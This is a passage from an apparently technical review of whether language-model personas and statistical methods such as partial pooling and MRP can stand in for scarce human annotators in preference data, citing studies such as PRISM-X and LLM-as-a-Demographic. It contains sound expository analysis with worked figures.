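Survey statisticians would call this imputation, which means replacing missing answers with estimates. Conventional imputation bases those estimates on the people who answered, so a statistician can examine who they were. A language model's estimates come partly from its training text, and nobody knows whose views that text contains or in what proportions. The estimates also come from the model's later tuning, which used preference data from annotator pools as narrow as the ones this method is supposed to correct.

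Matching personas to the census therefore corrects the mix of people but not the answers the model gives for them. In the A/B example, each group is half of the population, and 70% of A and 40% of B prefer reply 1, so the true average is 55%. Suppose a developer creates 500 personas from each group, and the model picks reply 1 for 70% of the A personas but 60% of the B personas. The estimate is 65%, ten points too high. Using 10,000 personas would reduce the margin of error to about one point, but the estimate would still be 65%.

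In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) applied established statistical tests of imputation to language models. They took 140 opinion questions from Pew's surveys, drew 500 respondents for each and deleted half of the answers. After filling the gaps, they estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology, with a 95% confidence interval. If the imputation method is sound, these intervals should contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

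Silicon sampling, which prompts a model with only a person's attributes, produced intervals that contained the true value 60% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and on which answers were missing. A standard statistical method that fills each gap with a similar respondent's answer reached 88% to 96%, and dropping everyone with a missing answer reached 89% to 96%. The best language-model method reached 88% to 91%, but its prompts included the answers of 100 similar respondents. Its accuracy also varied more by topic and was lowest in surveys about race and about gender and leadership.

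In some of the tests, people with a certain opinion were more likely to have missing answers, which is the problem of selection within groups. A statistical method trained on the remaining answers reproduces their skew. Language models prompted without examples were given none of those answers, and they matched the overall spread of the missing answers best. In principle, a synthetic annotator could therefore correct an error that weighting cannot. But Holtdirk and colleagues note that the model's outside knowledge can't be verified from the data, and its confidence intervals were still among the least reliable. They recommend using established methods for the main analysis and synthetic estimates to explore how far a conclusion might shift.

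### Twins of real people

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test for preference data. Kirk and colleagues asked 530 returning PRISM participants to discuss the original study's three kinds of subject (open, value-related and controversial) and their emotional wellbeing. For each subject, participants talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them.

All four were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One was the standard chat model with eight billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues had tuned a second with DPO on everybody's PRISM choices, and had personalised a third by tuning it in a similar way but with extra parameters for each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt, and in half the cases it was a larger model. People liked the personalised model best, narrowly ahead of the one tuned on everybody's choices, followed by the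 standard model and then the prompted one.

Kirk and colleagues then created a simulated twin of every participant. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the person's demographics, their own account of their values and what they had written about how an AI should behave. Most persona prompts contain far less. In one version of the experiment, the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

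Averaged over everyone, the models' scores from simulated rankings correlated with their scores from human rankings at 0.99 when the twins read human conversations and 0.98 when the twins had their own conversations. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because each is based on only four models. The twins that read human conversations also put the top two models in the wrong order.

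The results were much weaker for individuals. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, so tau is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| | Average tau | Same favourite | Favourite was listed first | Favourite was listed last |
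|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with their own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A tau of 0.22 means the twin and the person agreed on about 61% of pairs, and 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would give 50%. The top row compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same sitting, which agreed on about 79% of pairs.

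That human benchmark is probably too high. PRISM's participants sometimes gave quite different scores to an identical reply on different occasions, so people would probably agree with themselves less than 79% of the time if asked again on another day. The lowest figure is also partly due to the twin and the person ranking different conversations. But starting the twin's conversation with the person's own opening message made little difference, and twins that read the same conversations as the person still fell far short of the benchmark.

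The twins could get the averages right with little information about individuals because GPT-4o and most people share some preferences. Both were more likely to rank a model first if its replies were longer, more specific or more flattering, and the two tuned models wrote longer replies than the others. A judge with no information about the participant could have produced much the same overall ranking.

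GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best more than six times as often as the last. Because Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, this bias cancelled out of the averages and mainly added noise to the individual rankings. In a dataset that always listed the same kind of reply first, the bias would look like a real preference for that kind of reply.

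The twins also talked about different topics from real participants, tending towards familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real participants raised abortion, immigration to Britain, the war between Israel and the Palestinians, or events too recent for GPT-4o's training data. Conversations also varied much less from twin to twin than from person to person, and the gap was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people varied most.

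GPT-5.4 scored how natural the messages sounded on a ten-point scale, and people averaged 7.3 while the twins averaged 2.3. The twins tended to repeat phrases from their own profiles. They also flattered the models far more than people did. The model's next message tended to become more flattering after a person became more flattering, but less flattering after a twin did. Preference data from simulated conversations would therefore contain judgements of replies that real users would not have received.

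### Comparisons with simpler methods

Low agreement with individuals doesn't by itself show that a simulator is bad, since people with the same profile disagree with one another. A fairer test is to compare the simulator with the best prediction anyone could make from the same profile.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made that comparison with a lookup table. For each demographic profile, the table gives the most common answer among real people who match it. If too few people match, it uses a broader version of the profile. They built the table from half of a survey's respondents and tested it on the other half, alongside four language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama.

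The table correctly predicted 58.9% of answers to ten questions from the US General Social Survey. The best language model did equally well, and an ordinary regression reached 62.2%. On 16 questions about values from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the table got 38.8% right and the best language model got 27.7%. The models' errors were larger than the table's even when near misses received partial credit.

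Synthetic annotators could still be useful despite this comparison, because a lookup table needs real answers from the group in question. But it does mean that a developer who already has enough annotators from a group gains nothing by simulating more. The method has to be shown to work for groups with few or no annotators, where there is little real data to test it against.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to create synthetic counterparts from the profiles of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey. They then compared the synthetic and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès's best statistical prediction from the same profiles had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, so the models fell well short of what the profiles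 allowed. They also cite 19 studies of "digital twins", which were built from much richer data about each person but had an average correlation of about 0.2.

They trace the problem to what they call over-determination, meaning that the profile determines a synthetic person's answers far more than a real person's. The attributes in the profile accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers. The same attributes produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's synthetic answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. Running the same persona repeatedly did not restore the missing individuality, because the answers hardly changed between runs.

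Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration, with models making the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. When asked which group held a view most strongly, the models chose the wrong one in at least half of the cases.

A model that exaggerates the difference between two groups can still get the overall average right, but its personas can introduce errors when they are added to real data. Suppose it picks reply 1 for 90% of A personas and 20% of B personas, when the true figures are 70% and 40%. A fully synthetic sample with equal numbers from each group gives the correct average, 55%, because the two errors cancel. But a developer with 800 real annotators from A and 200 from B would create personas only for B. Adding 600 of them makes the groups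 equal in size, and reply 1 then gets 760 of the 1,600 votes, or 47.5%. That is 7.5 points too low, compared with nine points too high in the original pool, where reply 1 got 64%. Reweighting the 200 real members of B would have given the correct answer, provided they were typical of B.

Even with the right totals for every question, the individual respondents can be wrong. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of answers to 100 questions. For each real person they found the synthetic person with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on people whom the synthetic sample represents badly, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real people:

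$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{real} \to \text{synthetic}}}{d^{95}_{\text{real} \to \text{real}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the synthetic sample represents people as well as another sample of real people would.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (US) | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
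| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same six, corrected to the real totals | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

Drawing each answer separately produces people who make little sense, such as someone who prays daily and calls religion unimportant. Yet all six language models did worse than this method. Some produced respondents clustered around typical profiles, while others produced combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the survey. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people.

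For an ordinary reward model, this failure matters less than the exaggerated group differences, because its scores depend on how many people preferred each reply, not on whether one person's choices are consistent. The failure matters more for a model that adapts to individual users, the kind of model *PERSONA* set out to test.

### Better simulators

These tests mostly used simple methods. Kirk and colleagues describe their method as widely used but "relatively naive" and say it doesn't show the limit of what simulation can achieve. Chen and colleagues make no claim about simulators trained on human data. Kirk and colleagues advise anyone simulating preferences to shuffle the order of replies, start conversations from current news and adjust the simulator to write more like people.

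Some improvements need only a different prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked to answer as one person per call. It correctly estimated a 70% to 30% split when asked in a single call how the answers would divide. Chen and colleagues also got much closer to the real totals by asking for probabilities. A developer who wants to know how a group would vote on two replies may get a better answer by asking for the split directly than by polling a thousand personas. The estimate can still be wrong, particularly for a group that the model's training text describes badly.

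Adding detail to the persona seems to help less. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated choices between designs and found that detailed personas did not systematically improve the match with real people.

Newer models have not solved the problem either, though few studies have tested the strongest ones. Chen and colleagues found that larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest. In Kumagae and Kaneko's study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly represented respondents better than the cheaper models did, but neither beat the statistical model that links pairs of questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's samples also differed meaningfully from real ones for a seldom-studied national population. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026)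 compared 31 simulators with 451 people who had used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the real ones, and outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and the results may not hold for them.

Training a simulator on human behaviour looks more promising than prompting. In *AutoSim* (2026), which simulated people using a conversational search engine, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Simulated sessions were still easy to tell from real ones after several prompt rewrites, including one with examples of real messages, but changing the model's weights closed the gap. *HumanLM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulator that first describes a user's likely beliefs and emotions and then writes a response.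 In a live test with 111 participants, its responses resembled the participants' own more closely than the other simulators' responses did. Neither result shows whether a simulator would choose between two replies as a real person would, because it could write like that person without sharing their preferences.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did test such choices. Its 32 trained annotators compared replies from HH-RLHF, with "neutral" as a third option, then explained their decisions while watching a replay of their work. A language model predicted an annotator's new choices from up to eight of that person's past choices and explanations. On harmlessness, the best combination the paper recommends was right 58.1% of the time, 9.9 percentage points better than the same model without the examples. On helpfulness, it was right 55.8% of the time, 5.8 points better.

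The examples carried information about the individual, since another annotator's examples worked less well. But averaged over all the versions tested, the simulator was no more accurate than always guessing the person's most common label. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict. That is a bad sign for using simulation to replace people missing from the pool, because it is most needed for those who would have disagreed with the pool.

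The improved simulators also need data from real people. The method from He and colleagues needed past choices from every annotator it simulated, and collecting the explanations took about five times as long as recording what people did on the screen. *HumanLM* used 216,000 responses from 26,000 users. A developer who wants to simulate older Nigerians therefore has to recruit some of them first, both to train the simulator and to check it.

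## How well can a small group be estimated from its few real annotators?

Recruiting some members of a scarce group may still leave too few to show what the group prefers. A group that makes up 5% of PRISM's annotators has about 70 members among the 1,394 in the dataset that Sana and colleagues used, and about seven on their panel of 145. Suppose all of them compare the same two replies and split about evenly. The 95% margin of error is then

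$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which comes to 12 percentage points for 70 people and 37 points for seven. These margins cover only the luck of the draw. If the seven also differ from the rest of their group in some systematic way, the estimate could be further off.

If five of seven people prefer reply 1, the formula gives an impossible range of 38% to 105%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated how often such ranges contain the true figure. With fewer than 50 observations and a true figure far from 50%, the ranges often contained it less than 90% of the time, and in some cases only 60%. The Wilson interval, a safer alternative, gives 36% to 92% for the same five out of seven. A standard test could rule out an even split only if all seven people agreed.

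Even these calculations are optimistic, because members of a group seldom judge the same pair of replies. On some Community Alignment prompts, ten people compare the same replies, but a group that makes up 5% of the pool still contributes only 0.5 annotators per prompt on average.

Some studies exclude groups with too few annotators for a stable estimate, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) did with some demographic categories. This avoids publishing noisy estimates, but it also leaves out the groups for which a correction matters most.

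### Many judgements from few people

A developer can get more data on a small group by pooling its members' judgements on different prompts. The pooled judgements can show broader tendencies, such as how often members prefer the longer reply, but not how the group would choose between two particular replies. PRISM has about 40 comparisons per person, so seven people supply about 280. If these were independent, the margin of error would fall from 37 points to 6.

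They aren't independent. Someone who likes brief replies will choose them again and again, so 40 choices by one person reveal less about a group than one choice each by 40 people. Anglin adjusts for this with another of Kish's formulas:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(B-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements, $B$ is the number each person makes, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between people. If $\rho$ is 0, every judgement counts as a separate observation, and if it is 1, all of a person's judgements together count as one, however many they make.

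Anglin's simulations used a $\rho$ of about 0.1 for texts by the same author. The right value for preferences depends on the question, and is probably higher for something like a taste for brevity. At 0.1, the 280 judgements carry about as much information as 57 independent ones. Anglin also widens the range when there are few annotators, because seven people give a poor idea of how much people vary. With both adjustments, the margin is about 16 points. If the 280 judgements came from 70 people making four comparisons each, the margin would be about 7 points.

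Asking the same seven people for more comparisons soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of people divided by $\rho$, which is 70 judgements in this example.

Tracking each rater's behaviour across items can change how many raters a study needs to compare models reliably. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that this adjustment raised the best number from 40 to 100 for one measure on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. Some datasets don't allow any such adjustment. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the votes from Arena, a popular website for comparing chatbots, don't identify the voter, and that one person may have cast several.

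Weighting makes a shortage of annotators more serious. Suppose a group is 20% of the population but has only seven members in a pool of 145. Post-stratification gives each of them a weight of 4.1, about five times that of anyone else. If one of the seven switches from reply 1 to reply 2, the estimate for the group moves by 14 points and the estimate for the whole population by almost three. If two of the seven are lawyers who like replies full of caveats, a model trained on the weighted data may learn to add caveats, even though the group as a whole doesn't prefer them.

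*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes can change which language models rank highest, even without demographic weights.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a standard way to steady an estimate from a few people, called partial pooling or shrinkage. It blends the group's own result with the average for everyone:

$$\text{estimate} = \omega \times \text{group's own result} + (1-\omega) \times \text{overall average}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

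$V$ is the variance in the group's result due to chance, about $0.25/n$ for a yes-or-no preference. $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true figures. If the groups differ a lot (large $\tau$) and chance has little effect (small $V$), the group's own result gets most of the weight.

If $\tau = 0.1$, a typical group's true figure is about ten points from the average. For a group of seven people, $V$ is 0.036 and $\omega$ is 0.01 / 0.046, or 0.22, so the group's own members supply less than a quarter of its estimate and everyone else supplies the rest. For a group of 70, $V$ is 0.0036 and $\omega$ is 0.74.

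This is a good trade for most groups and a bad one for unusual groups. Suppose 60% of the whole population prefers reply 1. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error for a group that differs from the population by ten points and for one that differs by 30:

| Group's true figure | Annotators | Error using only the group's own data | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 19 points | 9 points |
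| 50% | 70 | 6 points | 5 points |
| 30% | 7 | 17 points | 24 points |
| 30% | 70 | 5 points | 9 points |

With seven annotators, the pooled estimate for the distinctive group averages 53% in favour of reply 1. A developer would conclude that the group slightly prefers reply 1, when 70% of its members prefer reply 2. Pooling always pulls a group's estimate towards everyone else's, so anyone using it to find out how a minority differs from the majority would underestimate the difference.

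### Partial pooling for individual annotators

Raj applied partial pooling to PRISM, but to individual annotators instead of groups. The method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and then adapts its scores to each person:

1. For each annotator, it fits a line, with its own slope and offset, from the reward model's scores to their ratings.
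2. It estimates how much slopes really vary between people. To do this, it takes the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracts the amount that chance would produce, using zero if the result is negative. This gives $\tau^2$.
3. It blends each person's slope with the average slope, using the formula for $\omega$ above.
4. It does the same for the offsets.

The fewer ratings a person has given, the further PEBS pulls them towards the average. Raj estimates that in PRISM, someone with six ratings keeps about 56% of their own offset, while someone with 49, roughly the average number, keeps 91%.

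PEBS predicted new ratings with a typical error of 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, 8.58% lower than the 25.5 points from a single line fitted to everybody. Most of the improvement came from fitting each person a separate line, which cut the error by 7.02% even without pooling. Pooling helped most when data were scarce. PEBS needed five ratings per person to beat the single line, while unpooled lines needed 20. With about three, PEBS did worse than the single line.

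We can learn little from the fall in error about which replies people prefer. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, so PEBS mainly corrects for some people giving higher ratings than others. The preferred reply had the higher adapted score in 68.34% of pairs, the same share as with the scores from the single line, because PEBS doesn't change the order of a person's scores. Raj did get higher accuracy by relabelling preference pairs with the corrected scores and training new models on those pairs, with gains of 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model.

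PEBS worked on PRISM with three different reward models but failed in some other settings. On MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators choose between replies on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% fall in error, but the error fell by 0.5%. This is discouraging because most preference data are choices, not slider ratings like PRISM's. In another test, Raj treated five aspects of quality, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. When the reward models were trained to score coherence, PEBS more than doubled the error for Yi-1.5-34B and nearly tripled it for Llama-3-8B, but it reduced the error for both when they were trained to score verbosity. Raj has no confirmed explanation for this difference.

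Even on PRISM, PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of annotators. It blends each person's estimate with the average for all annotators, not the average for their own group, so it does not estimate what the group prefers. Raj warns that people with few ratings lose the most individuality in this blending, and suggests checking the results separately for minorities if under-represented groups supplied fewer ratings.

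### How well does MRP estimate small groups?

MRP, the regression method that pollsters used on the Xbox sample, improves on simple pooling by using predictors. It pulls the estimate for a state with few respondents towards the figure expected for similar states instead of the national average. For example, if that state votes strongly Republican, its estimate moves towards the typical figure for Republican states.

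Two early studies of MRP with ordinary national polls found that it worked well, but one tested only two questions and the other six. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested it on 89 policy questions. For each question, they took at least 25,000 answers from a large American survey and treated them as the whole population. They then drew 1,500 respondents at random, used MRP to estimate opinion in every state, and compared the estimates with the full data, repeating this 200 times per question.

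A sample of 1,500 has fewer than 20 people in about half of the states, so estimating a state's opinion from it is similar to estimating a small group's preferences in PRISM. The average correlation between MRP's estimates and the true state figures ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89 questions. MRP's estimates were still usually more accurate than the raw average of each state's respondents.

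The regression used age, sex, race and education to describe people, and past presidential vote and religious conservatism to describe states. How well the personal attributes predicted opinion made little difference to the accuracy of the state estimates. What mattered was how well the state-level predictors worked and how much states really differed. Buttice and Highton confirmed this with simulated data, in which the average correlations were:

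| | States differ little | States differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state-level predictors | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Strong state-level predictors | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The early studies were optimistic because five of their eight tests concerned same-sex marriage (which both studies included), abortion, stem cell research or a presidential vote. States differ a lot on these topics, and in familiar ways. In Buttice and Highton's data, the average correlation was 0.81 for 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, and 0.51 for the rest.

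Preference data look more like the harder questions, where differences between states made up only about 0.9% of the variation in opinion. For an evenly split question, that is equivalent to a $\tau$ of about 0.05, half the value in the pooling example, so seven people would supply only about 6% of their group's estimate. Most links between demographics and preferences are also weak, and developers have no obvious equivalent of a state's past vote. National value surveys might help predict preferences by country, but it is harder to think of what would predict which replies people over 65 will like.

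A developer can't easily tell which case applies. Buttice and Highton found that a single sample does not reliably show how strong the predictors are or how much the groups differ. In their simulations, ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time did so 79% to 91% of the time overall, but were too narrow for some states and too wide for others. Doubling the sample to 3,000 hardly improved the estimates. Increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75.

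The case for MRP is stronger when estimating a whole population. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* notes that MRP can adjust for many attributes and their combinations with less loss of precision than conventional weighting. The blog post *Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) vs. survey sample weighting* quotes a health-survey study in which MRP was generally more accurate and more precise. Errors for individual groups can partly cancel in an overall average, so an accurate average doesn't show that each group's estimate is right.

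### MRP for language models

Researchers at Prolific have used a close relative of MRP to rank 28 language models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes their evaluation, HUMAINE, which recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry formula. In a contest between models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

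$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

$\theta$ is a model's general skill. $\Delta u$ is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Partial pooling keeps each adjustment close to zero unless the data support a larger one. To rank the models for the whole population, the researchers average the adjustments, weighting each by its group's share in the census.

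HUMAINE's main strength is its recruitment. The researchers divided people into 22 groups and recruited similar numbers for each, which gave every group between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Small groups therefore made up a much larger share of the sample than of the population, and census weights reduced their influence on the overall ranking. The usual repair does the reverse, giving large weights to a few people. Recruiting similar numbers for each group makes the overall ranking somewhat less precise for a given budget but gives every group a usable sample.

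The samples are still small once they are divided among the models. If comparisons were spread evenly, a group with 1,848 of them would have about 130 for each model, which gives a margin of error of nearly nine points on that model's win rate. Pooling reduces this margin but may hide some real differences. Some large differences were still visible. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

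The formula has no term for the individual participant, although people could take part more than once. This probably matters little, since 119,890 judgements on five questions come to about one comparison per person. A more important limitation is that the model only adds its adjustments together, so it would miss a preference that older Black Americans held but that neither older people nor Black Americans in general shared. The group rankings also can't be checked against anything like an election result, and all the participants had signed up to Prolific.

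### How many annotators does a group need?

For an evenly split preference, the margin formula can be turned around to give the number of people needed:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{\text{margin}^2} \approx \frac{0.96}{\text{margin}^2}$$

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many people. A developer may only want to know which reply most of the group prefers. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for this, $2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance of the true figure from 50%. With that many independent judgements, a standard test has a 90% chance of detecting the preference. The table combines the two formulas:

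| Margin of error | People needed from the group | Size of the whole pool if the group is 5% of it | Smallest majority reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 480 | 83% |
| 10 points | 96 | 1,920 | 67% |
| 5 points | 384 | 7,680 | 58% |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 21,340 | 55% |

By the same formula, the 70 people in PRISM would be enough to reliably detect a majority of about 69% or more. Small majorities are common when the replies come from similar models. Lee found that the winner got no more than 60% of the vote in 17.6% of the Arena match-ups with at least 200 votes.

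These numbers are for one judgement per person. Lee found that the clustering of votes had almost no effect, but checked only for clustering by prompt, not by voter. Repeated judgements reduce the number of people needed to estimate a general tendency, such as a preference for longer replies. If each person makes 40 comparisons, about 50 people are enough for a five-point margin when $\rho$ is 0.1, and about 125 when it is 0.3. Repeated judgements don't reduce the number of people needed to estimate a preference between two particular replies.

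Recruiting a few hundred people from one group need not be expensive. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, so 384 participants would cost about £860 before Prolific's fees. This assumes that Prolific has 384 members of the group to recruit.

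## Does a demographic prompt recover the judgements of a minority group?

Some groups are too small or too hard to reach for a developer to recruit a few hundred members. The cheapest substitute is demographic prompting, which asks the model to answer as a member of a given group. If it works, a developer could supply the missing judgements of Black annotators, for example, by adding one line to the prompt.

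In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini tested this on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used three of the five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined. In these three, people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate tweets were on five-point scales. They dropped groups with too few annotators, including Hispanic and non-binary people, which left 43,402 ratings from 971 annotators, or about six ratings per text.

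### Measuring closeness to a group

Two groups can give the same average rating and still disagree. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment whose writer hoped that old men would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Llama 70B then rated it with no profile, as a man and as a woman:

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
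| Four men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Four women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.76 to men, 0.64 to women |
| Model, as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% | 0.91 to men |
| Model, as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 to women |

The men and women have the same average, but the men chose the middle of the scale and the women were split. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. They read off the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each rating, took the share $q_k$ of the group that chose it, and calculated

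$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\right|$$

The sum is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. For the men, the running totals differ by 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35. Dividing this sum by four and subtracting the result from one gives a score of 0.91. Scores range from 0, when the two distributions are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they match perfectly.

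The effect of a profile is the change in this score when the prompt names the group. A profile can raise the score even if the model's ratings still match the group's poorly. In the example, the woman's profile raised the score from 0.64 to 0.67, but it made the model assign 84% probability to a rating that only half the women chose.

### Whom models match without a profile

Even when given no profile, the models matched White annotators better than Black ones. The gap averaged 0.089 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving 19% of the model's probability by one step on the scale. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was also closest to annotators with a college degree. The models matched men and women about equally well.

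Part of the racial gap arises because more White annotators rated each text, which made their ratings more spread out and easier for a model to overlap with. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and a few reversed in base models. Every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better than Black annotators.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual annotators on four tasks, without giving the models demographic profiles. Which groups the models agreed with more depended on the dataset, and the models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another. Disagreement among the annotators predicted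 the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Both used the same offensiveness and politeness data, and Brown and colleagues also found that the models were closer to White annotators on both tasks. In their study, the models agreed less with college graduates on offensiveness but generally more on politeness. Occhipinti and colleagues report the same split for instruction-tuned models. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 were closest to the least educated group.

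In another dataset, however, where volunteers on a research website labelled posts for toxicity, the models agreed more with non-White annotators. Brown and colleagues also put everyone who wasn't White into one group, which could hide a gap that affects mainly Black annotators. Models therefore seem to lean towards White annotators on some tasks but not all. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also found small leanings on legal questions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which were hard to see in single questions but statistically detectable across many.

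### What a profile changes

Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014, and moved them closer to every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect was close to zero, but it combined gains for White annotators and men with losses for Black annotators, Asian annotators and women.

Demographic prompts did most of their harm on offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its closeness to Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of its probability one step further from their ratings. The matching prompts lowered closeness to Asian annotators and to women by 0.035. On intimacy, only the prompt to answer as a Black annotator reliably lowered closeness (by 0.018), and on politeness none of the minority prompts did.

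To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared two quantities: how far each group's average rating really was from everyone's, and how far the profile moved the models. These are the figures for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
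| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings about 50% further than it should have. The female profile also shifted the models' ratings, although women's ratings hardly differed from the average. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

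Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a demographic profile elicits the stereotype that members of the named group take more offence, rather than the group's actual judgements. They suspect instruction tuning is the cause because base models with the same architecture did not show the same harm. The comparison can't identify which part of the tuning is responsible, since instruction tuning usually combines example answers, preference data and safety training.

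Exaggeration is probably only part of the explanation. If a model already rates everything as more offensive than a group does, raising its average rating by 0.080 reduces its closeness to that group by exactly 0.080. For Black annotators, a rise of 0.080 reduced closeness by 0.074, and for women, a rise of 0.039 reduced it by 0.035. The instruction-tuned models' ratings were therefore probably too high before the models received any profile. If so, even a rise of the correct size, 0.052, would have moved their ratings further from those of Black annotators. The Asian profile doesn't fit this account, because closeness fell by 0.035 while the average rating rose by only 0.010.

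The politeness results are similar. Without a profile, the models gave emails an average politeness of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everyone's. But only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed. A developer could easily mistake the better scores for evidence that the models had learned something about each group.

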